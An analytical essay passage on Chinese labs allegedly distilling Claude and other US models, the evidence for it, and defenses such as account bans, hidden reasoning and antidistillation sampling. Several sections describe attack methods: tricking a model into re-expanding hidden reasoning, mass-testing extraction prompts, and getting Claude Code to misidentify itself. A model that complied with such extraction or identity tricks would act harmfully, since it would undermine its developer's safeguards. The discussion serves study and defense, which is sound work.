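Anthropic compares IP addresses, request metadata, and the infrastructure that requests pass through to work out who is behind the accounts. Other companies had sometimes seen the same activity on their own platforms. The February evidence against Moonshot included request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's traffic matched its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model in the middle of the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

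Anthropic's September report describes some of the labs' methods in surprising detail. Alibaba added a fixed prompt to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. DeepSeek checked its own customers' requests for signs of coding tools such as Claude Code, then secretly forwarded some of those requests to Claude. It's hard to see how Anthropic could have learned about DeepSeek's internal checks from traffic patterns alone. Perhaps DeepSeek's engineers had Claude write some of the software involved, as Anthropic says SenseTime did.

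The attribution to particular companies is fairly convincing, but the exact counts are less convincing because labs share proxy services. Some accounts in one of Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In February, Anthropic described a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Each company's total therefore depends on how Anthropic sorted the traffic, and outsiders can't repeat the sorting without the records.

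Outsiders also can't check what happened to the text afterwards. Anthropic says Alibaba used it to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. That training took place on Alibaba's computers, and Anthropic hasn't published evidence that ties particular exchanges to a particular model.

### Is distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy?

The NSA, CISA and FBI published their joint advisory on September 8, two days before Anthropic's report. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens through millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The teacher models they list include versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

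According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests over APIs, cloud providers and resellers, and switched routes automatically when an American company blocked one. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into identifying as a MiniMax product.

The scale of the campaigns doesn't establish the agencies' boldest claim, that distillation is the "core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI strategy. The agencies describe billions of tokens, which is a modest amount even for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and very little next to pretraining. Anthropic's counts imply much more text, since 190 million exchanges of only 1,000 tokens each would total 190 billion tokens. But even a huge campaign could serve one stage of training while the lab does most of the work itself.

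To show that distillation is the core, the agencies would need to estimate how much worse the models would be without it. Their summary says that distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but not by how much.

Their evidence on particular models is also careless in places. The 18 entries on Moonshot's list of teacher models include GPT-3, a 2020 model whose outputs would do little to improve a modern model, and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI releases for free. The list also has separate entries for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, though they are the same model.

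### The Chinese response

China's Commerce Ministry first replied in July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, Moonshot's new model. The ministry called the accusations baseless, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research center. It argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for the accusations to make sense, and that many American companies have themselves distilled Chinese models.

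The ministry responded to the September advisory by calling distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

The ministry is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the complaint about fake accounts and stolen cards. The ministry's argument about timing is better, at least for some models.

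The companies seem to have left most of the arguing to the government. Alibaba hadn't answered a request for comment from the state-run Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. It didn't respond to Reuters in November either. Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic made its accusation against SenseTime less than three months later.

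### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

The Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which AsiaOne carried in November 2026, provides evidence that doesn't depend on American companies' private records. For example, Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese, scored and refined it, and trained smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents, then training a smaller model on those plans.

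Neither project looks like an attempt to catch up with the frontier. GPT-4o was almost two years old by February 2026, and the goal in both cases was a smaller model with a particular skill. But a company that was running thousands of fake accounts would be unlikely to describe them in a paper or patent, so we can't learn much from these documents about the campaigns Anthropic reported.

The review also found that official Chinese documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use, especially in manufacturing, but don't tell companies to distill American models. Beijing has known about the complaint since July, when US Commerce Department officials raised it with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. A US official familiar with the talks said the Chinese side made no concrete commitments.

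The same official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this. These are opinions from anonymous sources who may have an interest in the answer.

The official's view also has to be reconciled with Epoch AI's assessment in April 2026 that the lag was still roughly constant, after more than a year of alleged campaigns. Distillation may have kept the lag from growing as American labs pulled ahead in compute, without narrowing it.

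### Did Claude Fable 5 help train Kimi K3?

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The model came close to the best American models on many benchmarks. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot trained it using "significant" data extracted from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest generally available model. The agencies don't explain how they know this.

The dates make it unlikely that distilling Fable 5 contributed much to Moonshot's K3. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released the model on June 9 and suspended it for all users on June 12, when the US government placed it under export controls. Access returned on July 1. Moonshot therefore had about three days in June to use Fable 5, and another two weeks in July before it launched K3.

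Moonshot might have needed only three days to collect the text. At its average of 250,000 exchanges a day, it could have gathered 750,000, nearly as many as the examples DeepSeek used for its distilled models. Money wouldn't have been an obstacle either, since a billion output tokens would have cost $50,000 at Fable's price of $50 per million (Fortune, 2026).

The timing is tight because much of the work comes after collecting the text. *Kimi K3*, a set of outside research notes on Moonshot's technical report, describes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by reinforcement learning for nine specialist models, which Moonshot then combined through multi-teacher on-policy distillation. If Moonshot used Fable's answers for SFT, it needed them before any of those steps. Answers collected by June 12 would have left 34 days for everything else, including testing and preparing the launch, while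 answers from July would have left at most 15.

Lambert thinks that on this timeline, Fable 5 probably had no impact as a teacher for K3 or Zhipu's GLM-5.2, though it could help later models. Moonshot could have used Fable late in K3's training, to grade answers or supply a few last examples, so the agencies' claim isn't impossible. But I'd want strong evidence before accepting the word "significant".

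Anthropic's September report is also hard to reconcile with the agencies' claim. Anthropic says only one distillation case involved Fable or its Mythos-class models. That case is probably Zhipu's, because Anthropic describes Zhipu trying to use Fable for cybersecurity tasks and giving up when the model's safeguards interfered. Opus is the only Claude model Anthropic names in Moonshot's case.

Opus is also a much more plausible teacher for K3. Moonshot had been using Claude since before February, so it had plenty of time to use the results in a model released in July. Claude may well have contributed to K3, then, but through a different model from the one the agencies single out.

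Moonshot AI's release post, *Kimi K3* (2026), credits two design changes, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, with improving how information moves through long texts and through the model's layers. Moonshot also emphasizes that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model.

K3's better design and larger size don't rule out distillation, because they affect how much it could learn in pretraining, while Claude's answers would mostly have affected post-training. But an API can't provide the pretraining run for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so Claude can't be the whole explanation for K3.

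### Why heavy use is weak evidence of a large effect

The labs that used Claude most did not have the best models. In the February count, MiniMax's use was almost 90 times DeepSeek's. In the September count, Alibaba's was over six times Moonshot's and about 44 times Zhipu's. The strongest Chinese open-weight models that July were Moonshot's K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

A lab's place in the table doesn't show how much it gained from distilling Claude. It also doesn't prove that distillation is useless, since a lab that is behind has more reason to distill, a careful lab may escape detection, and text collected in July can only help models released later.

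A more basic problem is that many of the exchanges weren't training examples. Anthropic describes a wide range of uses:

- Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training.
- Zhipu made over 3 million exchanges in ten days in June, and most of them cleaned up text it had already collected.
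- Alibaba also had Claude help build its RL environments and its internal software for developing models.
- Xiaomi replayed its own users' coding sessions through Claude, and had Claude reconstruct the users' software environments and judge answers.

Some of these uses could be worth more than example answers, since good prompts and RL environments are both hard to come by. But a count of exchanges treats a finished environment and a routine cleaning job alike. (Moonshot's forwarding creates another difficulty. Anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's own service during those ten days may have partly tested Claude.)

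Agentic work inflates the numbers further. If a typical task took 50 requests, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cover about 3 million tasks.

There is also a limit to how much text a lab can use. Alibaba's traffic would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens if each exchange had the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens that Lambert assumed for earlier campaigns. That is at least four times as many tokens as the largest SFT run described above used. If Alibaba kept only one exchange in a hundred, it would still have 1.5 million examples, more than the roughly one million traces Microsoft needed to copy its own model.

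Whether the labs got Claude's full reasoning matters more than the number of responses they collected. Claude's API withholds the raw reasoning and returns a coded reference that lets the model resume its earlier thinking later in a conversation. Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions, and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. DeepSeek used the same method. Another lab ran over 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way to extract the reasoning, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. A lab with 100,000 complete reasoning traces could be better off than one with millions of final answers, but Anthropic doesn't say how many traces each lab obtained.

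Anthropic says that distillation produced significant gains in its own experiments, in areas such as coding and agentic work, with fewer exchanges than these labs collected. Published experiments on students and teachers make this believable, but Anthropic gives no numbers and doesn't describe the student models, so the size of the gains is unknown. Anthropic also had an unusually good view of MiniMax's campaign, which it followed from data collection to the launch of the finished model, but its February announcement includes no estimate of how much the model gained.

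The labs' persistence is probably better evidence that distillation helped. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. It presumably found the access valuable, although partly because it wanted a good coding assistant. Measuring distillation's contribution properly would require training the same model with and without the text from Claude, which only the labs themselves could do.

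### Western developers use Chinese models

The Commerce Ministry's claim that American companies distill Chinese models is true in at least one well-documented case. In July 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters. The company began post-training with supervised fine-tuning on text generated by open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It says this step took a small fraction of the compute and that most went into reinforcement learning, which involved over 30 million attempts.

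Inkling beat Kimi K2.5 on 15 of the 18 capability tests for which Thinking Machines gives both scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, it scored 63.8% to Kimi's 51.3%. So a lab can start from a teacher's answers and still overtake the teacher, if it has the compute for a long RL run. The teacher may still have contributed a lot despite the small share of compute, because RL can depend on a good starting point, as the experiments with small agents showed. Thinking Machines doesn't report how Inkling would have done without one.

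Other Western companies build on Kimi. Fortune reports that Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, used it to help build its Composer 2 agent.

These cases differ from the Chinese campaigns in how the companies got access. Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, so Thinking Machines could generate as much text as it liked without opening an account. That weakens the ministry's charge of a double standard, but only on access, because the training method is the same. If Moonshot trained K2.5 partly on Claude's outputs, some of what K2.5 learned from them may have passed to Inkling, even if Thinking Machines never sent Claude a request.

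## Can developers stop rivals from distilling their models?

Developers can make unauthorized distillation slower and less rewarding, but they can't fully prevent it while they sell the same text to everyone. An answer that explains a problem well to a customer is also good training data for a student model. Developers can try to keep distillers away from the model or make its answers less useful for training, but both approaches make the service somewhat worse for honest customers.

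### Checking customers and closing accounts

The simplest defense is to refuse service. Developers check who is opening an account, watch how customers use the model, and close accounts that seem to belong to a distiller.

Detecting distillation depends on comparing accounts, because a single request is seldom suspicious. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Many ordinary customers might send such a prompt, but it becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic has built software to detect coordinated activity and prompts designed to draw out Claude's reasoning. The company also shares technical details with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities.

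Distillers are rare, so even an accurate detector can flag many honest customers. As a hypothetical example, suppose 20,000 of a developer's 10 million accounts belong to distillers. A detector that catches 95% of those accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 19,000 distillers' accounts and about 10,000 honest customers' accounts. A stricter threshold would spare more honest customers but miss more distillers.

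Identity checks burden some groups more than others. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups because people most often used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts.

Bans alone haven't worked well. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. A committee report described by ASIS, an association of security professionals, found that Chinese companies kept their access through intermediaries after American labs tightened their controls. OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). That number is hard to interpret, since it would rise if OpenAI got better at detection or if distillation increased.

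A better measure is how much text distillers still get. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, cites early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. This is the most encouraging figure any developer has published, but Anthropic can only measure the traffic it recognizes. If distillers switched to routes it can't see, their harvest would appear to have fallen. The campaigns were also so large that a small remainder could still be useful. A 90% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave 15 million, and a 99% cut would leave 1.5 million, while DeepSeek trained the models it distilled from R1 on about 800,000 examples. Many exchanges aren't usable as examples, though, so a 99% cut could hurt distillers much more than this comparison suggests.

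### Hiding the reasoning

The leading American developers no longer show customers their models' raw reasoning. They provide a summary of it or omit it. This protects a model from distillation only to the extent that a student model would learn something from the raw reasoning that it wouldn't learn from the summary and the answer.

Hiding a model's reasoning clearly makes it harder to distill on grade-school math. The small Llama model in *The Distillation Game* scored 52% to 55% on the GSM8K problems after training on full traces, but only 3% after training on answers alone. It also learned from summaries, though less than from full traces. On the harder MATH problems, training on answers alone raised its score from 1% to 11%, and training on traces raised it only to between 12% and 16%. Hiding the reasoning would have protected little there, probably because such a small model couldn't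 make much use of it.

OpenAI found a similar advantage for full traces in an internal study of cybersecurity tasks. Student models trained on exact traces generally did better after SFT than those trained on summaries, and the advantage persisted after some reinforcement learning when the models had plenty of compute to work out their answers. Summaries therefore offer some protection, but it may not last. *The Distillation Game* cites work by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), who trained a separate model to reconstruct detailed reasoning from the summaries and answers that customers can see.

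Hiding the reasoning also fails if customers can get the model to repeat it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort to do this that began in the first week of July 2026. The people behind it manipulated the model into reproducing its own reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or accessing stored conversations.

In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described a defense that combines model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. OpenAI tested this defense with automated extraction attempts that adapted to the safeguards. The table shows their average success rate.

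| Where the reasoning came from | GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An earlier request | 54% | 0.2% |
| The current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The improvement in the first row is 270-fold, but a distiller would choose whichever route worked better. The best average success rate fell by a factor of 60, from 54% to 0.9%. Collecting 100,000 traces would have taken about 185,000 requests before, compared with about 11 million now, which is expensive and much easier to notice. However, these rates are averages over many methods, and a distiller needs only one that works.

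Hiding a model's reasoning also hurts honest customers. O'Shei (2026) objects in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an agent did. The reasoning isn't always reliable, but it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and it can let someone stop the agent before it does damage. OpenAI's API also drops the model's later reasoning when a customer edits an earlier message, even for ordinary reasons.

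### Answers that teach badly

A developer can change its model's text instead of hiding it, so that the text remains useful to customers but a student model trained on it learns less. The best-known method is antidistillation sampling (ADS), which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025. As the teacher model generates text, ADS adjusts its probabilities to favor tokens that would make a student worse. The developer doesn't know which model a rival will train, so it estimates the effect using a small model called a proxy student.

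ADS is slow because it has to estimate how each possible token would change the proxy's training. *The Distillation Game* proposes a cheaper method, called product of experts (PoE), which mixes the teacher's probabilities with the proxy's:

released probability ∝ (teacher's probability)^(1−g) × (proxy's probability)^g

The weight g sets the strength of the defense. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and the teacher gives the right one a probability of 90% while the proxy gives it 10%. With g at 0.65, the value the researchers used for GSM8K, the released model would choose the right token only 34% of the time. The defense has the most effect where the teacher is much more accurate than the proxy, which is also where customers most need the teacher. The two models agree on most tokens, so the average loss of accuracy is much smaller.

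The researchers tested both defenses on a 7-billion-parameter teacher. They trained one student on all the released examples equally, and a second, selective student with more weight on the examples most useful for the task.

| Teacher | Teacher's GSM8K score | Ordinary student | Selective student | Time to write an answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defense | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| ADS | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
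| PoE | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

ADS lowers the ordinary student's accuracy by 23 points, far more than the 5 points the teacher loses. Against the selective student, it lowers both models' accuracy by about 5 points, so the developer's customers lose about as much accuracy as the rival does. PoE does slightly better, lowering the student's accuracy by 7 points and the teacher's by about 6. The selective student only reweighted the text it had already collected, so a more determined rival could recover more of the lost accuracy.

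On MATH, the selective student scored about 13% under either defense, compared with 15% without one. The teacher lost less than 2 points, but it took 3.9 times as long to write an answer with ADS and 2.3 times as long with PoE. (These overheads might be smaller for a frontier model, because the proxy here was almost half the size of the teacher.)

ADS can also make the text unpleasant to read. One trace, for a problem about empty airplane seats, repeated the word "raid" over and over. The method is also sensitive to its settings. When the researchers replaced the proxy with one half its size and left the strength unchanged, the teacher's score fell to 21%. Adjusting the strength brought it back to 82%.

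Developers can also let the teacher reason normally, then rewrite its reasoning before anyone sees it. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues reported in 2026 that this cut a student's GSM8K score from 57.7% to 8.6%, while the teacher's score rose slightly. The reported result is far better than that of ADS, but *The Distillation Game* reports that the median trace in the training data Ma's team released had shrunk from 240 words to two. Customers would see almost none of the reasoning, so in practice this is another way of hiding it.

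### What counts as breaking a defense?

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim that a defense works is incomplete unless the defense's developers specify how many requests the distiller can make, how many different questions it has, and which API features it can use.

The distinction between requests and questions matters because good questions are scarce, while repeating one costs only the price of the tokens. Researchers had usually tested their defenses against someone who asked each question once and trained on the unedited answers. A real lab would at least clean the data first. When Libon and colleagues removed repetitive passages from ADS's outputs, the student's accuracy rose well above the level originally reported. This took no extra requests and no knowledge of how the defense worked.

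Some APIs let customers write the beginning of the model's answer, for instance to force it into a particular format. Libon and colleagues show that a feature like this can also affect whether ADS appears to work. Anthropic removed the feature starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so honest developers can't use it with those models either.

Companies have already deployed defenses that change what a model reads or writes. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, which showed that Anthropic's API could silently add descriptions of nonexistent tools to the model's instructions. A student model trained on those sessions would presumably learn to call tools that don't exist.

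Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes its announcement of safeguards against using the model to build competing ones. These make the model less effective, for example by modifying the prompt. Customers don't see them, so a customer who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model can't do the task or Anthropic has weakened it. Anthropic expected these safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. It described its separate measures against distillation as visible.

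### Training a model to be hard to distill

A developer can also train the defense into the teacher. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, used reinforcement learning with three goals:

objective = task score − b × distance from the original teacher + h × distance from a proxy student

The first two terms keep the teacher accurate and close to its original behavior. The distances are KL divergences. When h is positive, training also rewards the teacher for generating text to which the proxy assigns low probability, which should make the teacher harder to learn from. The same method makes the teacher easier to learn from when h is negative.

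The researchers tried this on Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, using student models with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. The scores below are for moderately hard math problems.

| Model | Gemma | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original teacher | 63.9% | 62.5% |
| Hard-to-distill teacher | 64.9% | 65.1% |
| Student before distillation | 41.3% | 52.6% |
| Student of the original teacher | 49.5% | 50.2% |
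| Student of the hard-to-distill teacher | 16.5% | 21.5% |

Both students performed much worse after learning from the protected teachers than before. The students often reached the right answer, started checking it unnecessarily, and switched to a wrong one. When the researchers had the teacher continue from the same point, it kept the right answer 89% to 95% of the time.

These results are the most dramatic of any defense, but they may not carry over to the dispute between American and Chinese labs. In the main experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities, which leading APIs seldom provide. A rival that buys text could throw out the bad answers before training. It would also notice if its student's scores collapsed and could look for another teacher. The method may be more relevant to companies that publish open weights, since anyone can compute those models' probabilities.

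This training can also harm the teacher. When Zhan and colleagues trained the Qwen teacher only on math, its score fell from 65.5% to 48.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, and from 32.1% to 19.5% on the harder SuperGPQA. The Gemma teacher retained much more of its performance. A developer would therefore have to test every skill its customers care about, after paying for an additional RL run. Nobody has published such a test on a frontier model.

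### Law and policy

Terms of service are a contract, so when a rival breaks them, a developer can do little more than close the account or sue for breach. Suing means proving who was behind an account opened under a false name, and then enforcing the judgment, possibly in China. An intellectual property professional told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough for a company to rely on in court.

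Copyright gives developers little protection against distillation. American copyright protects only works by human authors, so a developer may have no rights in text that its model wrote. Copyright also doesn't cover methods or skills, which are mostly what a distiller wants. Leading AI developers have argued in court that training on other people's copyrighted work is lawful, so they would struggle to argue that rivals may not train on theirs.

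Export law mainly covers goods, software and technical information, and a chatbot's answers don't clearly fall under any of these. The government can restrict a whole model, as it did with Fable 5 in June, but that also shuts out customers who aren't distilling it.

The White House issued a memo on distillation in April 2026, and members of Congress have proposed bills. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI advised companies mostly to do more of what they were already doing. According to Caixin Global, the agencies recommended improving detection, changing the responses sent to suspected distillers, and sharing more intelligence between organizations.

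Any new law would need to distinguish unauthorized distillation from the ordinary kind. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body for leading AI developers, describes authorized distillation as distillation within one company or under an open model's permissive license. This covers much of normal practice, but it doesn't clearly cover a university group that buys a few thousand answers from a closed model to train a small one.

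Lambert has warned that measures against distillation could have side effects on open research. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, relied heavily on text from other models, and public datasets often mix text from several sources. If using text from a prohibited source carried serious penalties, a company could pay lawyers to check where its data came from, but a small academic group would probably avoid the data altogether. A foreign lab already using false identities would have less reason to worry about the penalties.

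### The delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

A November 2026 Reuters story, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), provided the first evidence of how the defenses affect Chinese labs in practice. It covers both the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic added over the year and a US Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 and limits Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centers outside China. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a license to send American chips to a foreign data center that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

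| Model | Effect of the safeguards | Possible effect of the chip rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhipu's GLM-5.5 | Part of the reason it missed its November release | Could move the release from year-end to early 2027 or later |
| Moonshot's Kimi K4 | Slower work, by an unspecified amount | Could move the release to around mid-2027 if Moonshot loses all access to chips abroad |

Two people told Reuters that Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. Zhipu then hoped to finish by the end of the year instead, a delay of about a month. One of the two people said increasingly effective safeguards were partly responsible. The chip rule took effect after most of November had passed, so it can't account for much of the missed date, though Zhipu may have changed its plans in anticipation.

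Such a delay is technically plausible, because a lab that relies on a teacher's answers needs them before its main RL runs. But models of this size are often late for other reasons, and Zhipu has kept releasing models in the meantime. On November 23, it launched GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs as well as models three to four times as large.

Moonshot's major releases could come every twelve months or more instead of every six, but this forecast applies only if the company loses all access to chips abroad. The delay would come from the lost compute. Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents overseas chips to train its models, while Zhipu has partly opened a data center that runs on Chinese chips.

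The chip rule mostly threatens pretraining and RL, which a lab can't buy from a teacher, while the safeguards threaten the supply of examples for fine-tuning, which takes few chips. At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would take about five months to carry out the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for R1, but less than a day to fine-tune a student with 32 billion active parameters on 100 billion tokens. A lab that loses its chips may therefore have more reason to distill.

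All of this comes from anonymous sources, and several of the claims have only one source. People at a Chinese lab might prefer to blame Washington for a delay that was their own fault, and the story also benefits the American companies that built the safeguards. Zhipu and Moonshot didn't immediately respond to Reuters.

A person familiar with Moonshot also said that the company began distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to distill, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Google's and Meta's latest releases had reportedly made their models attractive substitutes. If this is right, the safeguards worked well enough to make Moonshot switch teacher models, but how much they slow it down depends on how good the best unprotected model is.

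## What happens if the strongest models are withheld or speed up their makers' research?

A follower can distill only a model it can access. If the leading labs kept their strongest models to themselves, rivals would have to learn from weaker ones. The leaders could also use those models to speed up their own research. Either change would leave a follower further behind, even if it had the same chips and staff.

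### Models that outsiders can't use

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but didn't put it on general sale. It gave selected organizations access, mainly to find and fix security flaws, and has restricted access to later Mythos models too. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026), an analysis of Anthropic's published scores, estimates that Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. The scores are from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months.

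Claude Opus 4.7, a public model that followed Mythos Preview, was a much smaller advance. According to Anthropic's figures, quoted in a reader's comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the company's earlier trend and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. The trend rose 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of it and Opus 4.7 less than one. A lab that distilled Opus 4.7 was therefore learning from a model roughly four months behind Anthropic's best.

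Some of 2026's mathematical results also came from models that the public couldn't use. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic credits an internal Claude model with finding the core of a surprisingly fast algorithm for a standard logic problem. Radar Digital reported in December that Google DeepMind used an internal version of Gemini 4 to prove one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. People outside the company sometimes get to use an unreleased model too. According to The Quantum Insider, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers.

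The models behind such results may not be far ahead of the public ones. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) guesses that one of OpenAI's results came from GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model that shared its pretraining. In *dprkay's Shortform*, also on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) looks at a chart of Anthropic's scores that includes unreleased models. Two of the unreleased models score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models with the same dates, which is about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace. On this evidence, followers miss between a few weeks and a few months of progress.

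### Teaching with a model that rivals never see

A leading lab can profit from a model without selling it by distilling it into a smaller model and selling only that one. In doing so, the lab can use all the access to the larger model that rivals don't get through an API. Epoch AI lists this kind of withholding, whether from everyone or from all but select customers, as one limit on how much distillation can help labs with little compute.

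Withholding its strongest model protects a leader less when the public model trained from it, the student, is nearly as good. In Xiaomi's experiments with specialist teachers, the student picked up 95% of a specialist's improvement in software engineering when the specialist scored the student's attempts, and 65% when the student only copied the specialist's written attempts. If an unreleased model improved by 100 points, then at those rates the leader's public student would gain 95 points, and a rival that copied the student's text would gain 65% of that, or about 62. The rival would have gained 65 by copying the unreleased model directly, so withholding it reduces the rival's gain by only three points.

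The leader has to sell a worse product to protect more. If the public student gained only 60 points, the rival would get 39. The percentages come from a single experiment in which all the models were the same size, so real losses could be larger. Losing access to the strongest teacher may also hurt a follower less than expected, since the strongest model has often been a poor teacher for small students.

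The leader's advantage is greater on problems that only the hidden model can solve. The public student may produce no correct solutions to these problems for a rival to copy, while the leader already has the hidden model's solutions to train its next model on. Leading labs rarely disclose which internal models they use as teachers, so outsiders can't tell how large this advantage is.

### Why labs sell their best models anyway

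Revenue from selling models pays for chips, so a lab that withholds a model gives up some of that revenue and, with it, some of the compute for its next model. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026.

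Customers and investors also judge a lab by the models they can use. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reported in July that Gemini 3.5 Pro, then Google's most powerful model in development, was months late, and that investors and competitors were questioning Google's position. A lab that withheld its best model on purpose would face much the same doubts, although Google's model was delayed rather than deliberately withheld.

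Withholding would work against followers only if all the leading labs did it. Moonshot reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models when OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to distill. A lab with a strong public model could also win the customers that the others turned away.

Kevin Xu argues in Interconnected that even a lasting restriction on models like Mythos and Fable would be only a "temporary setback". Xu expects it to hurt independent labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot most, because labs inside large companies have their own data and not every Chinese lab needs distillation. When Xu wrote this, around June 2026, Anthropic had publicly accused only independent labs of distilling Claude. It has since attributed more distillation traffic to Alibaba than to all the other accused labs combined, so Alibaba was evidently still interested in Claude despite having plenty of its own data.

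Xu's argument is strongest for skills that people can demonstrate, such as ordinary coding. A lab would find it much harder to hire people to replace a model that proves new theorems.

### Is AI speeding up research at Anthropic?

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

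The public part of the case is based on AECI scores, which have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores give 1.1 to 2.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7 and that recent internal models raised it to 1.9. Someone who sees only the public models can therefore underestimate the speed-up.

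In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Readers can't check the reasoning because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks followers could use that information.

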